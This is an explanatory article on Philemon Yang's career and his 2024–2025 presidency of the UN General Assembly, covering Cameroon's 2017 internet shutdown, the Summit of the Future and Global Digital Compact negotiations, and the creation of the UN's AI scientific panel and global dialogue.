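# Philemon Yang and the United Nations' work on AI governance

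## Yang's career and what a General Assembly President can do

Philemon Yang (born 14 June 1947) is a Cameroonian politician and diplomat. He was Prime Minister of Cameroon from 2009 to 2019 and President of the United Nations General Assembly from 10 September 2024 to 9 September 2025. Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Assembly resolutions on matters such as artificial intelligence do not bind states, but they can set up UN bodies and assign them work.

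During Yang's year as President, the General Assembly made two decisions on AI. In September 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI outside the military domain, and in August 2025 it created a scientific panel and a yearly global dialogue on AI. The member states negotiated and adopted both texts. Yang chose the ambassadors who led the talks on the panel and the dialogue. How much credit he deserves for the outcome depends on the powers of his office, which are more limited than the title suggests.

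### Career

Yang trained as a magistrate and studied law in Yaoundé and Ottawa. According to the biography in the United Nations' *President-elect of the 79th Session of the General Assembly* (2024), he entered Cameroon's government in 1975 as Vice-Minister of Territorial Administration and ran the ministry of mines and energy from 1979 to 1984. He then spent twenty years as Cameroon's envoy to Canada, fourteen of them as dean of the diplomatic corps, representing all the foreign envoys there on ceremonial and shared matters. He also chaired the intergovernmental committee for the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty on genetically modified organisms. Of the posts in his biography, this is the closest to international rule-making on a new technology.

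Yang returned to Yaoundé in 2004 as deputy secretary general of the presidency. President Paul Biya made him Prime Minister in June 2009, and he held the office until January 2019. Since 2020 he has headed Cameroon's system of national honours and chaired the African Union's Panel of Eminent Africans, which examines candidates for the Union's senior posts.

### The internet shutdown of 2017

Yang comes from Jikejem-Oku in the North-West, one of Cameroon's two mainly English-speaking regions. The government cut both regions off from the internet for three months in early 2017, while he was Prime Minister.

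The cut grew out of a dispute over language and law. According to International Crisis Group's *Cameroon's Anglophone Crisis at the Crossroads* (2017), lawyers in the two regions went on strike in October 2016 over the courts' neglect of the English common law, and teachers followed in November. Security forces broke up marches, and at least nine people died between October and February. In late November Yang formed a committee of ministers to negotiate with the unions and travelled to Bamenda, the capital of the North-West. The mission failed. He had brought no concrete proposals, and while he acknowledged an "Anglophone problem", other prominent English speakers in the government told the press there was none. His committee kept negotiating into January, and the government said it was ready to meet 21 of the unions' 25 demands. On 13 January riots broke out in Bamenda, the talks collapsed,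 and the protesters' coalition called a two-day "ghost town" strike, in which people stay at home and shops and schools close.

On 17 January the government shut down the internet, banned the coalition and arrested its leaders. Service came back on 20 April. Crisis Group says the shutdown lasted 92 days, while Kometa (2017), in the *Cameroon Tribune* newspaper article *Another Step Towards Dialogue*, says it lasted 93.

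A week into the cut, DW's *Internet shut off for English-speaking minority in Cameroon* (2017) reported that the minister of posts and telecommunications, Libom Li Likeng, had cited "propagation of false information" as a reason. When the connection returned, the communication ministry said "extremists" had used the strikes to spread damaging information online, according to Amara's *North West & South West Regions* (2017). The government kept the option of another shutdown, warning that it "reserves the right" to stop people using the internet to incite hatred, according to JURIST's *Cameroon restores Internet to English-speaking areas after shutdown* (2017). Disruptions returned, and by January 2018 Quartz had counted 206 days on which the internet in the two regions had been off or severely slowed.

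David Kaye, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, called the cut "an appalling violation" of that freedom in a statement of 10 February, carried in Freedex's *UN expert urges Cameroon to restore internet services* (2017). He also said it broke international law, as BBC's *UN expert calls on Cameroon to restore net services* reported. Internet Without Borders described it in *Internet restored in Cameroon a victory for citizens but vigilance remains* (2017) as the longest shutdown yet recorded in Africa. By early March the advocacy group Access Now put the economic loss at more than $1.39 million, without counting broken supply chains or lost remittances, and researchers and businesspeople were travelling to French-speaking regions just to get online.

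Those last details come from Kindzeka's (2017) *Anglophone Cameroon marks 50 days without the internet*, which also describes Yang's trip to Bamenda at the time. Biya had sent him there to get schools and businesses open again. Hundreds of youths shouted "Bring back our internet!" as his convoy passed. At a meeting there, Yang said that "Fear cannot build a country", and a cybercafé owner said that schools and businesses would stay closed until the internet came back and the detainees were released. A few days later, on 10 March, Yang toured two towns further north. Nnana (2017), in *Anglophone Crisis*, reports that he said myths and lies had misled English speakers and the ghost-town strikes were draining the economy.

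Quartz's *How Cameroon pressured mobile operators to shut down the internet* describes a letter in which the state telecommunications company, CAMTEL, told the posts minister that it had acted on 17 and 18 January to enforce the minister's instructions. Yang does not appear in that account, and Biya ordered the reconnection. Yang's documented role is therefore that of a negotiator, and it is unclear whether he had any say in the shutdown.

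Yang was formally at the head of the government that cut the internet, but President Biya held most of the power in it. Under Cameroon's constitution, as published on the ICT Policy Africa website, the President appoints and dismisses the Prime Minister, defines the ministers' duties and chairs the Council of Ministers. The government carries out the policy that the President sets, though the Prime Minister is head of government and is responsible for directing its work. Crisis Group found that in practice the presidency's secretary general did much of what a prime minister would normally do. It judged that English speakers were partly justified in believing that their Prime Minister had "no real power".

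### How the Assembly chose Yang, and what the post allows

The presidency of the Assembly rotates among regional groups of states, and it was Africa's turn for the session that opened in September 2024. Central African governments endorsed Cameroon's candidacy in January 2022, and the African states then agreed to put forward one candidate. IISD (2024), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, notes that Yang was the only official candidate. He answered questions from states and civil society on 8 May 2024, and the Assembly elected him by acclamation, without a ballot, on 6 June.

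The written powers of the post are mostly those of a chair. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, the President opens and closes the plenary meetings, gives delegates the floor, rules on points of order, puts questions to the Assembly and announces its decisions. The President may propose, but not impose, a limit on speaking time or an adjournment. The President "remains under the authority of the General Assembly", serves for one session, and has no vote; another member of the President's national delegation casts that country's vote.

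Most of the President's influence lies outside these rules, in how the Assembly prepares its larger agreements. Once the states have decided that they want a text, the President appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to lead the negotiation and draft the text. They consult the other delegations, write a first version (the "zero draft"), hear objections to it paragraph by paragraph, and revise it. The President sends each draft to all member states with a covering letter, and can press delegations that hold out or bring the parties together privately. A poor choice of co-facilitators may lead to deadlock, and even a good one gives the President no control over the wording, because the co-facilitators need a text that the states will accept.

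Towards the end of the talks, the co-facilitators or the President often put the draft under a *silence procedure*, which means it counts as agreed unless a state objects by a set deadline. If a state objects, or "breaks silence", the talks usually reopen on the disputed passages. A delegation that merely dislikes a paragraph therefore has to decide whether it wants other delegations to know that it held up the whole text.

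The agreed draft then goes to the Assembly. If no state asks for a vote, the President declares it adopted. This is called adoption without a vote, or adoption by consensus. It is weaker than unanimity, since states can still take the floor to reject particular paragraphs or explain how they interpret them. Any state can also demand a vote, and a majority can then pass the text over its objection. Sometimes the President is listed as having submitted the draft, but this is a formality, and the text is still the product of the states' negotiation.

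A President can also convene meetings and set up working groups on subjects he chooses, but governments decide what to do next. Yang did this most visibly for multilingualism. According to the United Nations' *Priorities of the 79th Session of the General Assembly*, he created a task force on it in his office and held a discussion with member states. Several of them then supported translations of the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement to which the Global Digital Compact is an annex, and the Pact became available in 27 languages beyond the UN's official six.

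### The vision statement of April 2024

Candidates for the presidency have to publish a statement of what they intend to do. *Vision and Mission Statement of Ambassador Philemon Yang* describes a "digital 21st century" marked by great progress in science and in information and communication technologies, with problems that were growing more complex and more global. It lists the digital divide, the gap between people or countries with good access to digital technology and those without, among these problems, alongside desertification, hunger and the arms race. It does not mention artificial intelligence.

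Yang said that the world already had the tools it needed but lacked "the political will to act", and that no country could deal with such problems alone. He noted that states were forming various groupings and centres of power, but did not believe that these had "the potential or even the actual capacity for action" of the United Nations. He gave no examples and did not apply the point to technology. His argument supports working through the UN, particularly the Assembly, where small states have the same vote as large ones. It gives little support to creating new institutions, because he promised faster delivery on commitments that states had already made, with finance, science and technology as the urgent means.

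Yang's most concrete promise was about appointing co-facilitators, a part of the job where a President has real discretion. He listed the negotiations he would inherit, "above all" the follow-up to the Pact for the Future, and promised to see them through, "in particular by appointing the right co-facilitators". He would choose them from different countries, considering gender balance, geographical spread, competence and integrity. Nobody had yet asked the Assembly's President to find co-facilitators for an AI panel; the Pact and the Compact created that need later.

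Yang mentioned AI in his acceptance speech on 6 June. He said it was magnifying opportunities and challenges so quickly that even convinced supporters of digitalization were "calling for rigorous regulation". He made no proposal of his own, though he mentioned the digital compact among the texts then under negotiation. The official list of priorities for his presidency has five headings, none of which is AI: peace and security, sustainable development, human rights, gender equality and multilingualism.

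### What the UN had done on AI before Yang took office

The Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, neither of which set up a permanent body. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March, which passed without a vote and with the backing of more than 120 other states. NE Herald's *UN General Assembly adopts 'landmark' resolution on promoting artificial intelligence* reported that it was the Assembly's first resolution on regulating the field. It called on states and others not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and urged help for developing countries. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is mainly about the gap between countries, and encourages richer states to share knowledge, train people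 and transfer technology on mutually agreed terms. It explicitly excludes military uses and asks the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries.

The proposal for such bodies came from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. Its final report appeared in September 2024, days after Yang took office. It recommended an international scientific panel to assess AI's capabilities and risks, and a regular policy dialogue in which governments and others would discuss how to govern AI. The July resolution had mentioned the forthcoming report and the talks on the Global Digital Compact, where states were already negotiating over both ideas.

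## The Summit of the Future and the Global Digital Compact, September 2024

Most of the negotiating for the Summit of the Future was over by the time Yang took his oath on 10 September 2024, twelve days before the Summit opened in New York. In September 2022 the Assembly had decided that the Summit would adopt a Pact for the Future "agreed in advance by consensus", a condition that Russia later said the text did not meet. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024*, six ambassadors led the talks, which took 18 months. Antje Leendertse of Germany and Neville Gertze of Namibia co-facilitated the Pact itself. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia led the talks on the Global Digital Compact and circulated their zero draft with a United Nations letter of 1 April 2024. Brian Wallace of Jamaica and Yoka Brandt of the Netherlands handled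 the second annex, a Declaration on Future Generations.

None of the three texts was finished. IISD's *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes Talks Continue* (2024) reported that states had broken silence on each over the summer. On 9 September the outgoing President, Dennis Francis of Trinidad and Tobago, announced that he would pass the Declaration to Yang to finalize.

### Objections to the Compact

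Eneström and Milambo put their third revision of the Compact under the silence procedure on 12 July, with objections due by 16 July. According to Surasky's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), those that objected included the European Union, the G77 (the main bloc of developing countries), the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Devex's *Who will control the internet* also names China and Russia among the governments that rejected the draft. Campaigners pointed out in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that the co-facilitators had published their earlier drafts but not this one. Outsiders had to work from a leaked copy.

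The main disputes were over internet governance, AI governance and how to monitor states' promises. When Surasky compared the leaked draft with the previous one, he found the most changes in the AI section. The global dialogue on AI was no longer "annual". A Global Fund for AI, on which the Secretary-General was to report within 12 months, was reduced to a request for "innovative financing options". Elsewhere, a target of basic digital skills for at least 80 percent of people had become "as many as possible". The co-facilitators had made these cuts before the deadline, but the states still objected.

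A fourth revision followed on 28 August and lasted about a day. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024) reported that India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia were among those that broke silence, mainly over human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns. The co-facilitators had already made concessions on shutdowns. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), which analysed an unofficial copy, found that they had dropped the requirement that restrictions on access be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Restrictions now had to follow national law and comply with international law.

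### The last days before the Summit

By the time Yang took office, the Pact was in more trouble than the Compact. His first documented step was routine. In a letter of 13 September 2024, he passed on a revised Pact from the German and Namibian co-facilitators, under a silence procedure that ran until 5 p.m. on 16 September.

The talks broke down on 19 September. According to Devex's *UNGA 79 special edition*, Russia objected to more than 25 provisions, including one that called for restraint in using AI in armed conflict. Pakistan objected on behalf of the Like-Minded Group, whose members include China, Cuba, Egypt and Russia. Devex counted five provisions in the group's complaint, while Global Policy UN Watch's *Down to the wire* (2024) lists three paragraphs, on shared responsibility for sustainable development, on sovereign debt, and on development and climate finance. Russia and its allies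 also objected to parts of both annexes.

Yang met delegations in groups and individually. On 20 September 2024 he sent all states the Pact and its annexes as draft resolution A/79/L.2. In a letter that day, he wrote that the "overwhelming message" he had heard was one of support, and he urged every state to join the consensus. The UN library's entry for the draft, United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), lists the President as its submitter. Submitting a draft is usually a formality, but this one was a text that several states openly rejected, and bringing it to the floor was probably Yang's most consequential decision of the Summit.

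Ten days later, his office went further, saying in the press release *Breakthrough in global governance marks High-Level Week* (2024) that he had "spearheaded efforts" to deliver the texts. The release credits the co-facilitators with leading the negotiations and does not identify any passage that Yang changed or any objector he persuaded.

### The session of 22 September

On the morning of the decision on the Pact of the Future, Secretary-General Guterres had three speeches ready: one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear, according to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*.

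The verbatim record, the United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), begins with an appeal from Yang, who said that the texts contained compromises by all sides and that "No internationally agreed document is perfect." He then gave the floor to Sergey Vershinin, Russia's deputy foreign minister, who argued that there was nothing to adopt, because the 2022 resolution required states to agree the Pact in advance and they had not. Vershinin said that delegations had never sat down together to go through the text by section and paragraph. He said the coordinators had written in what Western countries dictated and refused every Russian request to negotiate the disputed points. He did not blame Yang, who had inherited the problem and lacked time, but he hoped that Yang would "have the courage" to propose further negotiations instead of adoption.

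Russia's fallback was an amendment, A/79/L.3, dated 20 September 2024 and sponsored by Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia and Syria. It would have added a paragraph affirming that governments make the decisions at the UN and that the UN must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State". The second part comes from the UN Charter, which made it awkward to oppose on its merits. Vershinin also said the amendment would guard against duplicated work during a budget crisis.

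The Assembly never debated Russia's amendment. The delegate of the Republic of the Congo, which chaired the African Group that month, moved that the Assembly take no decision on it. (The Democratic Republic of the Congo, a different state, voted for the motion.) Yang read out rule 74, which allows two speakers for such a motion and two against before an immediate vote. Mexico seconded the motion. Its delegate said that Russia's text had never come up in the many rounds of negotiations, and that Mexico too had left out amendments it would have liked. Cameroon, Yang's country, also spoke in favour.

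Venezuela, speaking also for Iran and Syria, called the motion a "procedural manoeuvre" that showed the arrogance of certain Western states, although the African Group had moved it. Its delegate contradicted Mexico, saying that states had raised the substance of the amendment in the talks and the negotiators had ignored it. He also suggested that the UN's Office of Legal Affairs explain what "agreed in advance" meant. Belarus asked the Assembly to consider the amendment itself. Yang went straight to the vote without a legal opinion.

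The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Cuba, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. The 143 states voted not to take up the amendment, although the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* describes them as voting against it. There was no vote on the Pact itself.

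Some diplomats saw the result as a blow to Moscow because it came from Africa, where Russia has been gaining influence. ABC News cites Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and the Central African Republic as examples. None of the four appears in the United Nations record of the vote. Sudan voted against the African Group's motion and Algeria abstained, so the group was less united than its spokesman suggested.

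After the Assembly had dealt with the amendment, a UN official read out the expected costs. He could give no figure for the AI panel and the dialogue because nobody had yet decided how they would work. Yang then asked whether he could take it that the Assembly wished to adopt the draft. No state asked for a vote, and the Pact and its annexes became resolution 79/1.

Russia's procedural complaint had some merit because the states had not agreed on the text in advance. Any of the seven could have demanded a vote on the Pact, but none did. Russia and Argentina later dissociated themselves from the Compact, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China*. China, which had abstained on the motion, welcomed the Compact the next day, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024).

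### What states agreed in the Compact

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* has five objectives: to close digital divides, to spread the benefits of the digital economy, to keep the online world open, safe and respectful of human rights, to improve the governance of data, and to strengthen the international governance of AI. It applies only "in the non-military domain", while the Pact discusses autonomous weapons.

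Some of the promises outside the AI section are fairly concrete. By 2030 states are to develop ways to fund internet access for the 2.6 billion people still offline, and to connect all schools and hospitals. They also commit to "refrain from Internet shutdowns". DNSRF had found a reference to national law in the August draft of this commitment, but the final text omits it. Cameroon, which had imposed a shutdown in 2017, told the Assembly that it "firmly and fully" supported the text.

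The AI section opens with general aims. States recognize the need for a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" in which all countries have full and equal representation, and they give the UN an important role alongside national and regional efforts. They then undertake to do four things:

- assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- make national approaches to governing AI more compatible, by sharing practices;
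- help countries, especially developing ones, to build, use and govern AI systems;
- promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight", in line with international law.

None of the four has a deadline or a target. States make firmer promises in paragraph 56, where they commit to establish two new bodies within the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to have a geographically balanced membership and use existing research to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, no longer described as annual, is to bring together governments and "all relevant stakeholders", including companies, researchers and civil society, alongside UN meetings already scheduled.

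States left for later how large the panel would be, how its members would be chosen and how the dialogue would run. They asked Philemon Yang, as President of the General Assembly for the 79th session, to appoint two co-facilitators who would work out the terms with governments and consult others.

The remaining AI clauses are mostly about capacity. States call on standards organizations to work together on AI standards that uphold safety and human rights, and promise to promote AI systems that preserve linguistic and cultural diversity. They encourage partnerships that give developing countries access to open models, training data and computing power, and cooperation among developing countries on data sets and affordable computing. They also ask the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that take into account the proposal for a Global Fund on AI. In June, the draft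 had included a request for the fund itself. In the section on information, states call on technology companies to label or watermark AI-generated material.

Guterres called the Compact "the first truly universal agreement on the international governance of artificial intelligence". "Universal" overstated its support, given Russia's and Argentina's position. The American-led AI resolution of March had also passed without a vote. Unlike that resolution, the Compact included a commitment to create the two bodies.

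### Praise and criticism

Much of the praise for the Compact was for having a text at all. *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024) collects comments from seven people, including Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a policy institute. She called the consensus "perhaps a triumph" in a polarized world, but thought that states had stripped out much of the language on equity, along with commitments to fund anything beyond AI. Her deeper objection was that the Compact treats inequality as something technology can fix. She argued that most Africans are barely represented in the data behind AI systems, and that frameworks for "responsible" AI do not correct that.

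Financing concerned developing countries throughout the negotiations. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, describes financing as a key issue in the talks and lists the new forums among the Compact's main features. The adopted text includes several proposals for raising money but does not commit any government to a specific amount.

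Opinions on the Compact's treatment of human rights were divided. CEPA, a Washington think tank, saw the inclusion of human rights law as a victory for Western governments over Russia and China. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, found that the wording on rights had grown vaguer since the zero draft. Both can be right, since the final text kept the principle but dropped some of the detail. Barbora Bukovská of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 welcomed the reaffirmation of rights but noted that the Compact is not binding.

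The new bodies worried some people who did not want governments to control the internet. Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told Hendrix that the Compact "tried to do too much too fast" and moved debates deeper into the UN, where companies, engineers and campaigners have less say. But Timo Harakka, a Finnish member of parliament, called the AI panel "urgent and necessary" and hoped it would do for AI what the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has done for climate science.

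Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which rates companies, counted ten appeals to technology firms in the compact. He liked the specific ones, such as the call for clear terms of service, but distrusted the call for firms to help design their own accountability rules. He also thought a network operator could cite the pledge against internet shutdowns when under pressure to cut people off.

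### Yang's speeches

Yang gave three speeches around the Summit and did not mention AI in any of them. Speaking to former Presidents of the Assembly at South Korea's mission on 21 September, he said that the Pact and its annexes must guide states to ensure that technologies "always serve the common good of humankind" (Yang, 2024, *PGA Remarks at Special UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly*).

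He repeated the phrase the next day, right after the adoption. In *PGA Remarks at opening segment-Summit of the Future*, Yang (2024) listed the digital divide with conflict and climate change among the world's "profound challenges", and said that all nations, "regardless of size or wealth", must have a seat at the table. The line echoed his vision statement. It also fits the Compact's promise of equal representation in governing AI, but he did not make the connection. Guterres, speaking the same morning, did single out the AI agreement.

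On 23 September, in *PGA Remarks at the Closing Segment of the Summit of the Future*, Yang (2024) named the Compact and told states that "Our work does not end here." As next steps, he listed conferences on landlocked developing countries, financing for development and social development. He left out the AI panel and the dialogue, although the Compact had just given him a part in creating them.

On 22 October, a month later, Yang thanked the African Group. "You saved the Pact for the Future!" he told its members, according to the prepared text of *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Yang, 2024). He said that they had stood up "like one person" to save "one of the major legacies of my presidency". The group was not that united, since Sudan and Algeria were exceptions, and he was claiming a lot of credit for a text that others had negotiated for 18 months. He was probably right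 about the group's importance, because its motion let the Assembly set aside Russia's amendment without voting on a principle from the UN Charter.

In the same speech, he named the people he had appointed to lead talks on Security Council reform, the Assembly's working methods and a world social summit. He did not mention co-facilitators for the AI panel and dialogue.

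## What Yang said about AI and the digital divide

Yang made his fullest statement on AI on 24 April 2025, seven months after the Summit, at an event on *digital public infrastructure*. India's ambassador to the UN had invited him. Digital public infrastructure means shared digital systems, such as those for identity, payments and data exchange, that governments and companies can build services on. For example, a country can use a digital identity system to pay pensions, open bank accounts and keep vaccination records.

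### The speech of 24 April 2025

In *Remarks by the President of the UN General Assembly*, Yang (2025) spoke mostly about access to technology and came to AI near the end. He praised India's U-WIN, a digital system that lets any registered pregnant woman or child get vaccinated anywhere in the country. He said digital technologies, including AI and quantum computing, were cutting costs and opening up education and health care, but their reach had not grown as fast as the technologies themselves. He said 2.6 billion people were still offline, and that the effects of the digital divide were becoming more pronounced as technology changed how people live and work.

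Yang's remedy was the Global Digital Compact, which he asked governments, companies, the media and civil society to carry out. He described setting up the scientific panel and the global dialogue on AI as one of his mandates, although the Compact had asked him only to appoint the co-facilitators. He justified the two bodies by saying that "only at the United Nations can we pursue inclusive governance" of AI's development. He said AI could provide many of the solutions people had been seeking for a decade, but governments had to be vigilant about its risks.

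The speech is weakest where it moves from access to governance, because a panel that assesses evidence and a yearly meeting do not connect anyone to the internet. Yang may have meant that countries without the technology also have little say in how others develop it, but he did not say so. In his January briefing on priorities, he had made a stronger claim, that the panel would build a scientific knowledge base "to firmly close the digital divides". Better evidence might help governments decide where to spend money, but they would still have to find it.

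### How many people are offline

The figure of 2.6 billion people offline comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that counts internet users. The head of ITU also used it in a 2024 speech, describing it as a third of humanity. On 21 July 2025, a Vice-President of the Assembly read a text on Yang's behalf at a meeting on Africa's development. According to the text, 62 percent of Africans were offline in 2024, compared with 32 percent of people worldwide. The worldwide share is about 2.6 billion people, which matches the ITU figure.

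In November 2025 ITU estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline, and it lowered its figure for 2024 to 2.3 billion. Yang had used the accepted number at the time, but it was about 300 million higher than the revised figure. He also said in April that nine out of ten adolescent girls and young women in low-income countries lacked online access. He gave no source, but UNICEF had published the same estimate in 2023.

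These numbers measure whether people use the internet, not whether a country has the computing power, data and trained people to build AI systems or adapt them to its needs. The number of people offline can therefore fall while the gap in AI grows. Inter Press Service's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* reported in July 2026 that structural barriers were still deepening the divide. In a speech on South-South cooperation (cooperation among developing countries) on 28 May 2025, Yang mentioned the AI gap separately and suggested that these countries could narrow it by sharing resources and infrastructure.

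### The risks he named

In his April speech, Yang listed four risks: misinformation, disinformation (false information spread on purpose), cybercrime, and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). He was most specific about ransomware, which he said threatened the infrastructure that public services depend on. He called for more cooperation against organized crime. All four problems existed before today's AI systems, and he did not say how AI was changing them.

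In April and in his other main remarks on technology, he did not discuss the possible loss of human control over advanced AI systems or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Four days after the Assembly adopted the Compact, however, he said in a speech on abolishing nuclear weapons that the growing links between those weapons and technologies such as AI were "multiplying the danger of a nuclear catastrophe" (Yang, 2024, *PGA Remarks at the High Level Meeting to Commemorate the International Day*). He urged the nuclear powers to resume talks, renounce first use and reaffirm their moratoria on testing, but he made no requests about AI.

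The Compact covers only non-military AI, so the panel and dialogue that Yang later promoted were not designed to address this danger. Secretary-General Guterres was more outspoken on military AI. He called for a binding treaty by 2026 on weapons that can kill without human control in a video message to talks in New York (*Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*).

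The two men also emphasized different issues at the September 2024 general debate, the yearly series of speeches by world leaders. Guterres called the rapid advance of technology one of two existential threats, along with the climate crisis, according to the law and policy website Just Security. Yang's opening speech dealt with wars, nuclear weapons, debt and women's rights. On technology, UN News' *‘If we act together,’ we can overcome global challenges* (2024) reports only his remark that a widening digital divide was shutting out entire populations.

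When the debate closed on 30 September, Yang listed the harmful effects of technological and digital change among the problems that delegations had raised. On his first day in office, he had said in *PGA Remarks at the Opening of the 79th Session* that new digital tools often amplified prejudice and hate. He did not mention AI in either speech.

### AI as a tool for development

Yang usually presented AI as a means of reaching the Sustainable Development Goals, UN members' 2030 targets on poverty, health, education and other matters. His interest in India came from this view. Before visiting India from 4 to 8 February 2025, he told the news agency PTI in a written interview, published by OrissaPost, that he wanted to see how digital technology was improving lives "all the way to the grassroots level", especially in health care. He mentioned Co-WIN, the platform India used to manage its COVID-19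 vaccinations, and said he had been told it was instrumental in delivering two billion doses.

PTI also asked what part India could play in implementing the Pact for the Future. Yang replied that India had made great strides at home, including on AI, and should take an active part in the discussions and lead in carrying out the Pact's commitments. He did not say which Indian AI policies he had in mind. His examples were vaccination systems, which show what a government can do with good digital records but offer little guidance on how to govern AI.

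The text for the July meeting on Africa is similar. It describes a future in which farmers sell to world markets online, health workers diagnose disease with real-time data, and art students learn graphic design in "artificial intelligence classrooms". It says that African talent must lead the continent's innovation and that no country can close the gaps alone.

Yang said less about AI's drawbacks. At the end of his January briefing, he said that people were benefiting from AI, but that "human intelligence is irreplaceable". The following week, in *Remarks as delivered by the President of the General Assembly*, Yang (2025) told the ambassadors leading various UN negotiations that states had to use AI's potential while dealing with "governance gaps, regulatory needs and inequalities in access". This is a fair summary of the Compact's approach and is no more specific than the Compact itself.

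On World Press Freedom Day, 3 May 2025, Yang and the presidents of UNESCO, the Economic and Social Council and the Human Rights Council issued a joint statement. According to the United Nations' *Transcript of the Press Briefing by the Spokesperson* (2025), they called on states to renew their commitment to freedom of expression and to work together on the challenges and opportunities of new technologies. The subject was delicate for Yang, who had been Prime Minister when Cameroon shut down the internet in its English-speaking regions in 2017. He also recorded video remarks for UNESCO's event on AI's impact on the media, held in Brussels on 7 May.

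### Three dialogues on carrying out the Pact

Yang had more control over three informal meetings he convened in 2025 on putting the Pact into practice. He chose their topics. States could not make decisions at the meetings, but used them to compare experiences and prepare for the Pact's 2028 review.

The first, on 26 March, covered how to pay for the Pact and help countries carry it out. Yang asked for debt relief, trade rules that leave developing countries room for their own policies, and more technical cooperation. He called this cooperation especially urgent in the digital field, where "we must invest in infrastructure, technology transfer, and skills development". These requests are more practical than anything in his April speech, though he did not mention AI or say who should pay or how much.

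The United Nations' *Informal Interactive Dialogue on the Implementation of the Pact for the Future* (2025), a summary of the meeting by Yang's office, records member states' strong support for the scientific panel and the global dialogue. It also records their proposals for a global fund to give countries fairer access to new technologies. Guterres told the meeting that his staff were working on a report the Compact had requested on voluntary ways to finance AI training and capacity. The summary does not name the states that spoke, so it does not show how widely they supported a fund.

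The second dialogue, on 19 May, was about measuring progress. The Pact has 56 actions and, by Yang's count, 361 commitments. In his prepared text, Yang urged states to reuse existing indicators and spare developing countries extra reporting. This advice suits commitments with numerical targets, such as internet access, but is harder to apply to the Compact's AI section, where states promised things like "robust human oversight" without setting a target. According to IISD, some delegates worried that UN80, Guterres's programme to make the UN cheaper and more efficient, would overshadow the Pact.

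On 17 July the states discussed the 2028 review. Yang wanted to link it to three events that would precede it: a 2027 forum on the development goals, a high-level meeting on future generations, and the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly is due to hold in the session that opens in September 2027. According to the UN summary, he said the 2028 review must not be merely procedural and should give a clear account of progress and remaining gaps. The states agreed that the 2028 review and the Compact review should fit together.

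Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital technologies, told the July meeting that states were finishing their negotiations on the panel and the dialogue. Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, estimated that governments were responsible for about 80 percent of the Pact's actions. Yang could therefore draw attention to unfinished work but do little of it himself, and his term would end well before either review.

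Yang returned to AI in his last speech as President, on 9 September 2025. In the speaking copy, the United Nations' *PGA Remarks, "Closing of the 79th Session"* (2025), he welcomes the creation of the panel and the global dialogue in one sentence, in French, just after crediting the Assembly with an inclusive and transparent process for carrying out the Compact. Although he had claimed the Pact as his own achievement when he thanked the African Group, he did not do the same for the panel or the dialogue.

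### Does AI governance belong at the UN?

Yang did not justify the word "only" in his April speech. His reason for using it was probably one he had given at the Summit, that the UN is "the organization where all nations have a seat at the table". Guterres made a more modest claim in September 2024, when he said that the UN was uniquely placed to host dialogue and cooperation on AI, according to Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA79*.

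The best evidence for Yang's view comes from a 2024 report by Guterres's advisory body on AI. According to Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025), the report found that 118 countries had joined none of the main international initiatives on AI governance and that only seven, all of them developed, had joined every one. The 118 make up more than 60 percent of the UN's membership. But the advisory body counted only initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the OECD, two groups of mostly rich countries. The finding shows that these initiatives left most states out, but not that a body outside the UN could never let them in.

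The US government objects to UN-level AI governance on other grounds. In September 2025, two weeks after Yang left office, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. This was a change of position, since the United States had led the Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024. The objection describes the panel and the dialogue poorly, because neither has any power to control AI. It is still a serious problem for Yang's argument, because many of the leading AI companies are American, and rules that their own government rejects may not affect them much, however many other countries helped to write them.

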